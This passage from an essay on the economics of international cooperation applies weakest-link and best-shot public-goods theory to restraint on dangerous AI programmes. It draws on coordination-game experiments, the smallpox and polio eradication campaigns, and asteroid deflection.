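| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | | |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

Any level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and the best for everyone is 7. But a player who chooses 7 gets only $0.10 if somebody else chooses 1, while a player who chooses 1 is sure of $0.70. Going up one level costs 10 cents and returns 20 if everyone else goes at least that high, so it pays on average when the chance that they all will is better than even. In a pair, the other player has to be more than 50% likely to go that high. In a group of 16 whose members choose independently, each of the other 15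 has to be about 95% likely to do so.

*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford 1991) describes the experiments. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University played in groups of 14 to 16, typically for five to ten rounds at a time, and could not talk to one another. After each round, the experimenters announced the group's lowest effort. Players' first choices varied widely, but later choices fell, and within ten rounds 72% of the players had dropped to an effort of 1.

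Some of the same students later played in pairs, with the same payoffs. When the pairs stayed together, 90% of the players reached 7 within seven rounds, although they had usually just played in a large group that failed to coordinate. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend. A player in a lasting pair can choose 7 for a round or two while losing little money, lead the other player to choose higher, and benefit for the rest of the game. If partners change, someone else gets the benefit. States deal with the same governments year after year, so the lasting pairs are the better comparison.

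Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, combines these results with those of several similar experiments. The table gives the lowest effort in each group's fifth round.

| Players in the group | Number of groups | Groups with a lowest effort of 7 | Groups with a lowest effort of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
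| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The sharpest fall is between two players and three. The figures for eight and nine players come from only seven groups, and a later experiment was less discouraging. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) had eight groups of eight play for 30 rounds. Three groups held the highest effort for a stretch in the middle, while four others sank towards 1. In each of their three groups of 24, the lowest effort was 1 in every round.

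### Growing a group slowly

If pairs succeed and large groups fail, a group might do better to start as a pair and add members. Weber tested this with groups that grew from two students to 12 over 22 rounds, using the original payoffs minus 40 cents. Only two students played in the first five or six rounds. The others then joined on a schedule that everyone knew in advance, nearly always one at a time.

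In nine sessions, students waiting to join sat in the room and saw the lowest effort in each round. In three more, they waited elsewhere and joined without knowing the earlier results. Another five groups started with all 12 members.

| How the group reached 12 members | Number of groups | Lowest effort at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Grew, and newcomers knew the history | 9 | 7, 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 in the first round with 12 |
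| Grew, and newcomers did not know it | 3 | 1, 1 and 1 in the first round with 12 |
| Started with 12 | 5 | Never above 4, and fell to 1 in every group |

Three of the nine groups kept the highest effort as they grew to 12 members, which no group that started at that size achieved in even one round. Another three reached 12 members with a lowest effort between 3 and 5, though one of those soon fell to 1. The remaining three had already collapsed. Growth therefore improved the odds of success without making it likely. The evidence is also weaker than it may appear from the table because there were so few groups. When Weber counted each group as a single observation, the advantage of the nine over the others was not statistically significant at the usual level.

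The newcomers' knowledge seems to have mattered a great deal. A newcomer who has watched a group choose 7 round after round has good reason to expect another 7, but one who hasn't has to guess. The existing members know when a newcomer is guessing, so they have a reason to lower their effort too. In each of the three sessions without a visible history, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 on their first turn. All three groups were down to 1 by the time they had eight members.

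The pace of growth also mattered. In a related experiment, Weber had a student manager for each group decide when to add people. All four managers first grew their groups too fast, and the lowest effort dropped. Two of them started again more slowly and reached 12 members with lowest efforts of 6 and 7.

Groups can also grow without a manager or a fixed schedule. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave groups and groups merge, in a version of the game where larger groups could earn more. Large, efficient groups came to prevail in most of the experimental communities. They grew from small groups whose members chose the highest effort and seemed to trust one another not to panic if effort occasionally dipped.

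### Longer games and better rewards

Gradual growth doesn't help a group that is already large and stuck at low effort, but its members may learn to cooperate if they play for long enough. In a 1998 experiment by Berninghaus and Ehrhart, one group in six reached the highest effort when the game lasted ten rounds, but five in six did when it lasted 90.

Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, tested the idea on a larger scale, with 78 groups of four in Copenhagen. Some groups played ten rounds and others 50, and some played for five times the stakes per round. Three of the 38 groups in the short games and four of the 40 in the long games finished at the highest effort. Higher stakes made no clear difference either.

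The Copenhagen result is strong evidence against relying on repetition alone, but the game was also hard. An extra unit of effort returned at most 1.5 times its cost, compared with twice its cost in the original experiment. Going up a level therefore paid only if the chance that all the others would do so was above two thirds, rather than one half as in the original. Multiplying the stakes by five doesn't change that threshold, because the loss if someone doesn't go up grows in the same proportion as the gain if everyone does.

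In a 2006 experiment summarised in Organizations and Markets' *Coordination (Games) in Organizations* (2006), Jordi Brandts and David Cooper let groups of four sink to a poor outcome and then increased the benefit of coordinating relative to its cost. Coordination improved, and large increases worked no better than small ones. The groups also tended to keep their higher effort after the experimenters reduced the benefit again, so a temporary reward may be enough to move a small group to a better equilibrium.

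In large groups, the improvement may not last. Van Huyck and colleagues made effort free for some of their failed groups of 14 to 16, which left nobody with a reason to choose less than 7. By the fifth round, 96% of the players chose 7, according to Crawford. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84% dropped to 1 within five rounds. A few players had chosen less than 7 even when effort was free, and the lowest choice sets the level for the whole group.

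### Talking and making treaties

Unlike diplomats, most players in these experiments can't talk to each other. Letting them exchange messages before they choose often helps. *Knowledge acquisition or incentive to foster coordination?* (2022), a weak-link experiment with craftsmen, attributes the effect to reassurance, because players learn that the others also intend to choose high effort. A promise to do so is fairly believable in this game, because a player who intends to choose 1 will get $0.70 whatever the others do and gains nothing by misleading them. But Riedl and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that communication reliably produces the best outcome only in very small groups, with mixed results in somewhat larger ones.

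*Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025) provides the closest laboratory counterpart to a treaty. Groups of eight first played ten rounds of the original game, and their effort declined as usual. In each of the next ten rounds, players could volunteer for an agreement like the treaty that Caparrós and Finus modelled. Before confirming, volunteers learned how many others had volunteered. The agreement took effect only if every volunteer confirmed, and it bound members to the lowest level that any of them proposed. Players outside it chose their own effort, which still counted towards the group's minimum.

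Nine groups played this version for ten rounds each. Players started an agreement in all 90 rounds and confirmed it in 80, and 41 of the confirmed agreements included all eight players. The downward trend stopped, and effort was significantly higher than in groups without this option. But when all eight belonged, the lowest effort averaged 5.6, which is surprising because a complete agreement makes it safe to propose 7. Of the theories Caparrós and colleagues compared, only one that allows for substantial player errors could explain the shortfall.

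They also tried harsher payoffs, under which anyone who chose more than the group's minimum got nothing. Players then confirmed 45 of the 46 agreements that all eight wanted to join, but only three of the 32 that left somebody out. With the original payoffs, they had confirmed 39 of 46 incomplete agreements. People were evidently much less willing to commit themselves while others remained free to choose if a lower choice by one of those others would leave them with nothing.

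Agreements like these may work only for certain goods. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, studied agreements to contribute to a summation good and found that they almost never formed when groups had eight or 12 people instead of four. In the larger groups, fewer people were willing to accept the rules, and those who were willing struggled to agree unanimously. Detemple and Kosfeld point out that larger groups are more likely to contain people who disagree. The rules of the two experiments differed in other ways, but the contrast fits the theory, since people gain from free riding only with the summation good. If AI restraint is mainly a summation good, the success of the groups of eight is a poor guide to it.

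### Excluding people who do too little

Riedl and colleagues obtained the most impressive results by letting players choose whom to interact with. In each round, every player chose an effort level and proposed links to other players, and a link formed only if both sides wanted it. A player's reward depended on the lowest effort among the players they were linked to, and it increased with the number of links they had.

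| Group size | Choice of partners | Number of groups | Average lowest effort over 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 8 | 2.9 |
| 8 | Yes | 10 | 6.3 |
| 24 | No | 3 | 1.0 |
| 24 | Yes | 3 | 5.4 |

In nine of the ten groups of eight whose members could choose their partners, the lowest effort reached 7 within ten rounds. Total earnings were 45% higher with this choice than without it in groups of eight, and 64% higher in groups of 24.

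In the smaller groups, players rarely rejected anyone whose effort had at least matched their own. But when a partner had chosen less effort than they had, and the least among their partners, they cut the link 38% of the time. About 72% of the players rejected in this way raised their effort in the next round. In about half of the cases, rejecting someone lowered the rejecting player's own earnings at first. Before long, nearly everyone was choosing an effort of 7 and interacting with everyone else, so players rarely had to reject anyone.

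Exclusion is much less effective against a global danger, however. In this experiment, a player who drops a careless partner is no longer affected by that partner's low effort. Caparrós and Finus compare exclusion to the travel bans of the COVID-19 pandemic, and doubt that such bans can work for long when countries are so closely connected. A state that expelled another from an AI agreement would still suffer the damage from the expelled state's programme. It could withhold trade or technology as a penalty, but this would not protect it.

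### From students to states

The effect of group size probably carries over to states, because every additional member is another possible source of a low contribution. We can't infer from the experiments how quickly the prospects for cooperation worsen as the number of states rises. Governments can negotiate for years and put their commitments in writing, so three or six of them might do better than three or six students who can't communicate. But a government that secretly planned to go ahead with a dangerous system might gain a lead over its rivals by persuading them to hold back. Its promises would then be less believable than those of a player in the minimum-effort game, who has nothing to gain from lying.

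The players in these experiments also have identical payoffs, while states don't, so states may need payments as well as talk. In 2020 Caparrós and Finus listed the lack of experiments with unequal players and payments among the gaps in the research.

Students learn the group's lowest effort accurately after every round, whereas governments may have to rely on intelligence about programmes that other states want to hide. Seeing every individual choice seems less important, since Crawford reports that it made little difference in the original experiment. But a false report that somebody had cheated could start a decline that a true report would have prevented. Yang and colleagues' observations suggest that group members can learn to tolerate an occasional bad signal, though this is harder when the signal might mean a catastrophe is coming.

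In the laboratory, a bad round also costs a student only a dollar or so, and the student can try again in the next. Two of Weber's managers succeeded only after a failed first attempt, but governments might not survive such a failure if a single dangerous programme could do irreversible damage. The Copenhagen experiment raised the stakes fivefold, but a player could still earn at most about 80 US cents in a round, so it doesn't settle how people behave when the damage could be irreversible.

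These differences matter for starting an agreement small. Weber's waiting students couldn't lower the group's minimum until they joined, but a capable state outside an AI agreement can run a dangerous programme whenever it likes. In the ten-state example where one programme does all the damage, if two states restrain while any of the others runs a programme, the two do worse than if they ran their own. They then have no success to show possible members and no reason to keep restraining.

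A small start is more promising if only a few states are capable at first. Suppose that two of the ten can build the forbidden systems and the others become able to do so one at a time. The states that can't yet build them are in much the same position as the waiting students. By the earlier figures, each of the first two needs to be only about 33% sure that the other will show restraint. Once all ten are capable, each needs to be about 89% sure of every other state, but by then they may have seen years of restraint.

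For this to work, each state would have to join before it became capable, or very soon after. The members might have little control over the pace of growth, which would depend on how fast the technology spread. If several states became capable at once, the group might have to expand suddenly, which is how Weber's managers failed on their first attempts. Candidates would also need convincing evidence that existing members had kept their word, so members might have to show inspection results to governments that had not yet joined.

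Where the members do control the pace, Weber's results favour admitting new members only once the group is steady, rather than on a fixed timetable. Members should also be careful about what each admission leads the others to expect. In one of Weber's groups, the lowest effort fell by 1 when new people joined, and several players eventually began to expect this and lowered their own effort in advance. If an AI agreement relaxed its terms to admit one new member, the existing members might likewise begin to prepare for the next concession.

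## Smallpox and polio eradication as tests of the weakest-link account

Disease eradication tests the weakest-link account outside the laboratory, because a disease that survives in one country can return to all the others. Smallpox is the only human disease that governments have eradicated. They have been trying to eradicate polio since 1988.

### The share of people who must be immune

Barrett (2003), in *Global Disease Eradication*, combined game theory with a standard model of epidemics. The central quantity in that model is *R*₀, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If vaccination protects a fraction *p* of the population, each case leads to only (1 − *p*)*R*₀ new ones. The disease dies out once that number falls below one, so the critical share of people who need to be immune is

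1 − 1/*R*₀.

For polio, *R*₀ is about 6 and the critical share is about 83%. For measles, *R*₀ can be more than twice as high, which raises the critical share to 92% or more.

A country has eliminated a disease, in Barrett's terms, when its vaccination coverage is at least the critical share. The world has eradicated the disease when every country where it circulated has eliminated it. If those countries have coverage *p*₁, *p*₂, ..., *p*ₙ, eradication therefore requires

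min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) ≥ 1 − 1/*R*₀.

A country that vaccinates 95% of its people against polio can't make up for one that vaccinates 60%. Raising the lowest coverage from 60% to 80% wouldn't eradicate the disease either, because that country would still be below the threshold every country has to pass.

Eradication is a weakest-link good because a poorly vaccinated population can keep a disease going by itself. This depends on people mixing mainly within their own countries. If everyone in the world were equally likely to meet everyone else, Barrett notes, only average coverage would matter, and one country's extra vaccinations could compensate for another's shortfall.

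Governments also face an ordinary free-rider problem at home. As coverage approaches the critical share, an unvaccinated person's risk of infection approaches zero. Some people will then prefer to skip the vaccine if it has any cost or side effects. Barrett shows that voluntary vaccination will therefore never eliminate the disease, so a government has to persuade, pay or compel some citizens before the country can do its part in eradication.

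### The last infected country

Unlike a dike owner on Anarchia, a country that vaccinates too little still benefits from its neighbours' vaccinations, because fewer infections reach it. Its government therefore has less reason to vaccinate when other countries vaccinate more.

This makes it uncertain whether a country will want to complete eradication. *Eradication versus control* (Barrett, 2004) distinguishes four cases for identical countries.

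| Is eradication worth its cost to the world? | Would a country eliminate the disease while others still had it? | Would it do so once all the others had? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Countries control the disease but don't eradicate it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Every country eliminates it without an agreement |
| Yes | No | Yes | Coordination game |
| Yes | No | No | Prisoners' dilemma |

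The prisoners' dilemma arises because the last country to eliminate a disease rids the world of it, but its government counts only the benefit to its own people. That benefit is also smaller once other countries have eliminated the disease, because fewer infections come in from abroad.

Suppose ten identical countries have a disease that costs each of them 12 a year, and each can eliminate it for a one-time cost of 100. When nine have eliminated it, the tenth loses only 3 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, saving 3 a year for ever is worth 60 today, so the tenth country won't spend 100 to do it. But the other nine have to keep vaccinating in case the disease returns. If the tenth country eliminated the disease, they could each stop spending, say, 5 a year on vaccination, which would save them a total of 900 in today's money.

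The nine countries could easily cover the missing 40, though each would rather the others paid. They could not rely on the World Health Organization (WHO) to force the tenth country to act. The WHO can adopt regulations against the international spread of disease under its constitution, but it can't punish states that ignore them.

### Smallpox

In 1959, the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, unanimously approved a Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox. It set aside no special funds, and most countries did little, as Fenner, Henderson and colleagues (1988) recount in *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of their history of the campaign.

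In 1966 the Assembly voted on a budget of $2.4 million for the following year. According to Barrett, this came to about $50,000 for each country that needed a programme, and it passed by only two votes. The vote mattered because all members pay into WHO's regular budget, including those that vote against an item. Voluntary gifts were much harder to obtain, and all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the campaign's first seven years.

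When the intensified campaign began in January 1967, smallpox was circulating continuously in 31 countries and territories. It infected 10 to 15 million people a year and killed perhaps 1.5 to 2 million. Most industrialised countries had already eliminated it but kept vaccinating because travellers could bring it back. The United States, which no longer had smallpox, was spending about $150 million a year on protection against it.

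Several countries that had stopped transmission soon had to do so again. East Pakistan stopped it in 1970, but returning refugees brought the virus back in 1972, after the war that made the territory independent as Bangladesh. Botswana had an epidemic that spread from South Africa. Ethiopia contained its last outbreak in August 1976, but refugees from its civil war had carried the disease into Somalia, where the last natural outbreak occurred in October 1977. These reinfections directly support the weakest-link account, since countries that had eliminated smallpox lost that gain when a neighbor failed to.

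The countries that lagged behind mostly wanted to get rid of smallpox. Barrett puts India's gain from eradication at about $150 million a year, compared with an extra cost of about $17 million. India had tried to eliminate the disease on its own and failed because it lacked the technical and managerial expertise. An assurance that other countries would succeed could not have supplied that expertise.

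WHO and foreign donors supplied much of what was missing. Before 1967 WHO had employed no more than about six medical officers on smallpox, but its smallpox staff eventually grew to more than 100. They trained and advised tens of thousands of national health workers. WHO also paid for petrol, vehicle repairs and travel allowances. These were small expenses, but a lack of money for them could stop a national programme. When a government delayed, WHO officials sometimes appealed directly to the head of state. Fenner and colleagues credit this persuasion with overcoming the reluctance of several national authorities.

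Some governments had weaker incentives than India's. In Brazil, South Africa and parts of eastern Africa, most smallpox was a mild form that killed few people, so health ministries had more urgent concerns. By late 1975, Ethiopia was the only country where smallpox was still endemic, and it had the mild form. This resembles Barrett's last-country problem, in which the last country with a disease has relatively little to gain from eliminating it. But Ethiopia also had few roads, few health services and widespread civil strife, so weak incentives only partly explain why smallpox persisted there. Foreign staff and money, helicopters and many local volunteers helped to eliminate it.

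### Who paid

The benefits of smallpox eradication far exceeded its costs, though Barrett's estimates of the ratio differ. In 2003 he put it at about 90:1. The 2004 paper gives about 450:1, and *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) puts it above 400:1.

Eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, which is worth $45 billion at a discount rate of 3%. Barrett gets the 450:1 ratio by dividing that by the roughly $100 million that came from international sources. The countries with endemic smallpox spent about another $200 million of their own. Including that spending lowers the ratio to about 150:1, and also raising the discount rate to 5% lowers it to about 90:1. Barrett doesn't show the calculation for the 2003 figure, but these two changes would account for the difference.

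Some countries would have gained from smallpox eradication even if they had paid the entire international bill themselves, so they should have preferred doing that to letting the campaign fail. Barrett estimates that the savings to the United States alone were worth about $5 billion, or 50 times that bill. Yet the campaign was short of money almost to the end, and it got through its most intensive phase only after Sweden and other countries contributed more.

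Barrett's first explanation is that the United States may have held back because it hoped others would pay and thought countries sharing the benefit should share the cost. His second is that the gains were spread so thinly within each country that nobody had much reason to lobby for them. On the second point, Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* suggests that strong public opinion could make governments pay for global public goods even without a world authority to compel them.

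Fenner and colleagues put more weight on doubt. A costly campaign against malaria had recently failed, and many donors didn't believe anyone could eradicate a disease. But with benefits at 50 times the cost, even a 3% chance of success would have justified the whole expense to the United States. Doubt also doesn't explain why support remained barely adequate in the last months before transmission stopped, when most of the world was already free of smallpox.

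Governments free rode on the cost of helping other countries, but as far as this evidence goes, none kept smallpox to save money. The free riding on aid fits Caparrós and Finus's account, in which aid to the weakest member largely turns a weakest-link good into a summation good.

### Polio

The World Health Assembly adopted the goal of eradicating polio in 1988. The disease was then endemic in 125 countries and paralysed about 1,000 children a day. By 2003 it was endemic in only six countries, with fewer than four cases a day.

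The remaining polio cases have proved far harder to prevent. *Challenges to global measles eradication* reports that the whole polio effort was meant to take 12 years, and *Global trends in measles publications* gives the original target year as 2000. Barrett reported in 2004 that the programme expected to reach zero cases around 2005. By 2018, according to *Global trends in measles publications*, the programme had moved the target to 2022.

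Wild polio (the natural virus, not strains descended from the vaccine) is still endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghanistan had confirmed 42 wild cases in 2026 by 23 October, twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Afghan health authorities attribute the increase to the return of many refugees from Pakistan.

Pakistan had reported ten polio cases in 2026 by late November (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026*, 2026), compared with 31 in 2025 and an estimated 20,000 a year in the early 1990s (Xinhua, *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026*, 2026). The two countries had therefore reported at least 52 cases in 2026, as many as in all of 2025. Polio paralyses only a small fraction of the people it infects, so these cases indicate much wider circulation.

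Governments' incentives don't explain this very well. Pakistan planned to vaccinate more than 45 million children in a single week in December 2026, so it does not seem to be leaving the work to others. Vaccinators have trouble reaching every child, especially in areas of armed conflict, and some parents refuse the vaccine.

The most damaging refusal came from the Nigerian state of Kano, which became the weakest link even though the national government supported eradication. In 2003 and 2004, Kano's leaders claimed that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that cause sterility, and they stopped taking part in national vaccination campaigns. Polio spread through Nigeria and on to ten other African countries, and eventually to Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Indonesia. WHO persuaded Kano to resume vaccination, but other countries had to run emergency campaigns across an area with more than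 300 million people.

Similar suspicions persist. Adepoju (2026), in *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built*, describes a household head in Bauchi, another state in northern Nigeria, who thought the vaccine might be a foreign plot to reduce the local population. A community organisation asked a respected Islamic leader from a nearby settlement to talk to him. After several days of conversation he agreed, and members of his family received the vaccine. This work is slow, and it has to continue when hardly any cases are left and parents have the least reason to fear the disease.

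Funding is falling too, and Adepoju reports that this is forcing countries to decide which parts of the polio system to keep. That system includes the laboratories and surveillance networks that would detect a new outbreak. The United Kingdom has decided to end its direct funding of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that runs the campaign. Doctors warn in Levin (2026), *World Polio Day*, that the decision could weaken eradication worldwide at a time when vaccination rates are falling and the virus is appearing more often in sewers.

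Each missed deadline also makes it harder to win support for the next eradication campaign. *Challenges to global measles eradication* attributes donors' reluctance to back measles eradication partly to the cost overruns on polio, much as the failure to eradicate malaria had discouraged support for the smallpox campaign.

### Stopping the live vaccine

Even if wild polio disappeared, countries would still have to agree on how to stop using the oral vaccine that had eliminated it. The vaccine is cheap and contains a live, weakened virus. Vaccinated children can pass this virus to others, which spreads immunity to people whom vaccinators miss. Occasionally, however, the virus regains its ability to paralyse as it passes from person to person and can then start an outbreak.

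Such outbreaks are most likely where few people are immune. A country that stops vaccinating has a growing number of unprotected children, and a neighbour still using the live vaccine can expose them to a virus descended from it. The safest choice therefore depends on what other countries do. If all the others stop, a country can stop too, which saves money and avoids causing new cases through its own vaccine, but if even one continues, the rest may want to keep vaccinating. This is another coordination game that one country can spoil, and it would begin after the campaign seemed to have succeeded.

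Stopping the live polio vaccine everywhere at once wouldn't remove the danger completely. Vaccine virus may keep circulating unnoticed after the last dose, and some people with immune disorders shed it for years without symptoms. In 2004 WHO published preliminary model results that put the chance of an outbreak within two years of a worldwide halt at more than 60%.

Countries can protect themselves on their own with an injected vaccine of killed virus, which can't cause outbreaks. It costs more than the oral vaccine, requires trained staff and doesn't spread immunity from child to child. For a rich country, it is a tolerable alternative to relying on everyone else, like the inland wall Brooks describes on Hirshleifer's island.

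But if countries keep vaccinating indefinitely, they lose much of the financial reward for eradication. Barrett cites an estimate that the world would save $1.5 billion a year after polio eradication, but only if vaccination stopped. Without that saving, the incentives may look more like those for a summation good. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* (Klepac, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models diseases for which vaccination must continue even after local elimination. Each country in the model benefits from its neighbours' vaccinations and is tempted to do less itself. Among 15 identical countries, the stable coalition had three members, the same size as in the standard model of summation goods. Larger coalitions would have achieved higher coverage but were unstable.

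### Universal participation in practice

Smallpox could be eradicated without every country joining an agreement, as long as every country was free of the disease. Several large countries were outside WHO when the Assembly adopted its goal in 1959. China was still not a member when the intensified campaign began, but it eliminated the disease on its own. Conversely, the unanimous vote of 1959 achieved little because governments didn't follow it with money or action. For AI restraint, the equivalent would be that no capable state runs a forbidden programme, whether or not it has signed a treaty. Kano's refusal suggests that a signature would not be enough if a government couldn't control the firms or regional authorities under its law.

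Far fewer states may also have to change their behaviour than are at risk. In 1967 only 31 countries and territories had to stop endemic smallpox, although many others had to guard against its return. Only a few states may be able to build the most dangerous AI systems at first, but others could gain that ability later, just as smallpox could return to countries that had been free of it.

The eradication campaigns also had benefits short of eradication. A country that vaccinated its children saved lives at home even if another country failed, and the polio programme has prevented a vast number of cases without eradicating the disease. If one AI programme can do all the damage, an agreement that leaves out one active programme may have no such partial benefit to encourage its members to continue.

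Barrett's last-country problem may still have a counterpart in AI. In the ten-state example where one programme does all the damage, if nine states held back, the tenth would gain 1 and lose 3 by running the only programme. But without rivals it might work more slowly and carefully. Suppose this reduced the expected damage from its programme to 0.8 for each state. The tenth state would then make a net gain of 0.2 by going ahead, even though the programme would cause total expected damage of 8. The others' restraint would have made defection more attractive, just as vaccination abroad makes elimination less attractive to the last infected country. Whether a lone programme would be that much safer is an open question.

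An AI agreement would also need a way to find out whether everyone was complying. Smallpox was unusually easy to detect because it caused a rash that villagers could recognise, but some governments still concealed cases. Before other countries felt safe enough to stop vaccinating, international commissions of scientists visited 63 countries to check that the disease had gone, in most cases at least two years after the last known case. Indonesia told its commission it could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone, and most other countries did the same. Polio is harder to track because most infections cause no obvious illness. In Sudan, laboratory studies in 2004 revealed that one type of wild poliovirus had been circulating undetected for more than three years, although standard measures of surveillance had looked satisfactory. A secret AI programme might be even harder to find because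 the people running it could hide it.

Governments had little reason to hide smallpox for long, because no state gained power by keeping it in circulation. A state that kept developing AI while others held back, however, might gain a military or economic lead. The closest parallel with smallpox came after eradication, when countries stopped vaccinating and a secret stock of the virus became a more dangerous weapon than it had been when most people were immune. Some governments have since stockpiled vaccine in case of an attack.

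## Best-shot goods and provision by one state or a few

Eradicating smallpox required every infected country to eliminate the disease, but only one person had to discover the vaccine. Such discoveries are best-shot goods, for which only the largest contribution counts, so it is most efficient to have one supplier. The remaining questions are who that supplier will be and who will pay.

### One supplier among ten states

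Suppose a technique costs 2 to develop and would protect all ten states from some danger. It might be a vaccine, a way of deflecting asteroids or, if others could copy it, a method of keeping AI systems under control. If the protection is worth 3 to each state, a state gains 1 by developing the technique itself, 3 if another state develops it, and nothing if no state does. There are ten equilibria with a single supplier, one for each state, and in each of them the states gain 28 in total. A second supplier would add 2 to the total cost without adding any protection.

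As in the game of chicken, each state would like another to give way. If they choose at the same moment without consulting each other, there is a further equilibrium in which each develops the technique with some probability *p*. A state leaves the matter to chance only if both choices bring it the same gain on average, which requires

3[1 − (1 − *p*)⁹] = 1.

This makes *p* about 4.4%, and the chance that nobody acts is about 64%. The total gain averages only 10. With two states instead of ten, the chance that nobody acts is 44%, so the good is less likely to be provided when more states could provide it. States that can watch one another should do better, because a state that sees nobody else acting can still step in if there is enough time to avert the danger.

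Now suppose the protection is worth only 0.5 to each state. All ten together would still gain 3, but no state will pay 2 for something worth 0.5 to it, so several have to share the cost.

| States sharing the cost | Gain to each state that pays | Gain to each state that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.3 | (none) |

A group of four states would break even, and each member of a group of five would gain 0.1. But if one of the five left, the other four could still go ahead without loss, and the state that left would gain 0.5. If states go ahead when they are indifferent, as in the earlier examples, the stable group has four members, who gain nothing. If states go ahead only when they gain, it has five. A larger group would divide the bill among more states without adding protection.

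Real states differ in wealth and in how much they want the good. Cornes and Hartley prove that when contributors can choose how much to supply, every equilibrium of a best-shot game has exactly one supplier. There is one such equilibrium for each contributor willing to supply the good alone.

They also show that a contributor may gain by paying someone else to take over. In their example, two people each have an income of 8, and each person's payoff is their private spending multiplied by the amount of the good. Whoever supplies the good spends 4 on it and gets a payoff of 16, while the other gets 32. If the person who expects to be the supplier first gives 4 to the other, the recipient has 12 and is the only one willing to supply the good. The recipient then spends 6 on it and gets 36, while the giver gets 24. Both are better off than without the transfer, and it is clear who will supply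 the good.

### Asteroid deflection

Barrett's example of a best-shot good is asteroid deflection. If an asteroid were large enough to kill most people on Earth, any state able to stop it would gain far more from stopping it than the mission would cost, even if no other state contributed. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid, and measurably shortened its orbit around a larger one. With enough warning, one country could probably deflect a dangerous asteroid alone.

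States have less incentive to stop an asteroid that would destroy a single region, especially while nobody knows which region it will be. Each country then has only a small chance of being hit, so its expected benefit from a mission may be less than the cost. This resembles the case in which the technique is worth 0.5 to each state.

A mission may also fail, in which case a second one isn't wasted. Suppose that each attempt costs 2 and has an independent 80% chance of saving each of ten states from a loss of 3. One state will still make the first attempt, because its expected benefit of 2.4 exceeds the cost. A backup raises the chance of success to 96%, which is worth another 0.48 to each state and 4.8 to all ten. The group should pay for the backup, but no single state will. The rich country that reliably makes the first attempt may therefore provide too few backups.

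Other countries may want a say in the mission even if they pay nothing towards it. A push too weak to make the asteroid miss Earth would still move the point of impact, possibly from one country to another.

### Who pays in the laboratory

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared the summation, weakest-link and best-shot rules. They wanted to explain why people free ride much less than traditional theory predicts, and suggested that many public goods may not follow the summation rule. They expected people to free ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, as Hirshleifer had argued in 1983.

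In one version of the experiment, players contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules. When players contributed simultaneously, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal. Moving first helps in a weakest-link game because the first player can contribute a lot, knowing that the second will do best to match it. In a best-shot game, it helps because the first player can contribute nothing and leave the second to choose between paying for everything and going without.

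People don't always accept such a lopsided outcome. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A selfish responder would accept almost any offer, but people often reject offers below 30% of the sum, and the most common proposal is an even split. *Considerations of fairness and strategy* (Prasnikar and Roth, 1992) compared this game with the best-shot game and found that the unequal outcome predicted by theory was rare in the ultimatum game but common in the best-shot game.

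A later experiment suggests why. In *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002) had 126 University of Wisconsin students play one of three games for 14 rounds, in pairs that changed every round. Each player could buy units of a public good at 10 cents each. If players are selfish, one should buy eight or nine units and the other none in all three games. When players moved in turn, for example, the first should earn $1.14 and the second $0.35.

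| Game | Average amount of the good, last five rounds | Pairs at the predicted outcome, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summation, both choose at once | 7.2 | 1% |
| Summation, one chooses first | 6.6 | 17% |
| Best-shot, one chooses first | 7.3 | 61% |

The pairs ended up with about as much of the good under the best-shot rule as under summation, which qualifies the claim that free riding is worst under best-shot. The main difference was who paid. Under summation, two players could share the cost by buying four units each and enjoying all eight. If they did the same under the best-shot rule, they would enjoy only four and waste the rest. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people tend to depart from the selfish outcome when they have an alternative that is both more equal and better for whoever is at a disadvantage.

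Unlike these students, states can jointly fund one programme and share the cost without duplicating the work. The prospect of meeting again may also discourage free riding. In *Testing Static Game Theory with Dynamic Experiments*, Botelho, Harrison and colleagues (2005) paired players, as Harrison and Hirshleifer had, and used a summation game. The share of players who free rode completely was 40 percentage points higher when they knew they would never meet the same partner twice than when partners changed at random. A government that always left the work to others might likewise suffer for it in later negotiations.

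### The free driver

Sometimes acting is so cheap that the danger is that one state will act against the others' wishes, rather than that every state will leave it to the others. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, calls such a state a free driver.

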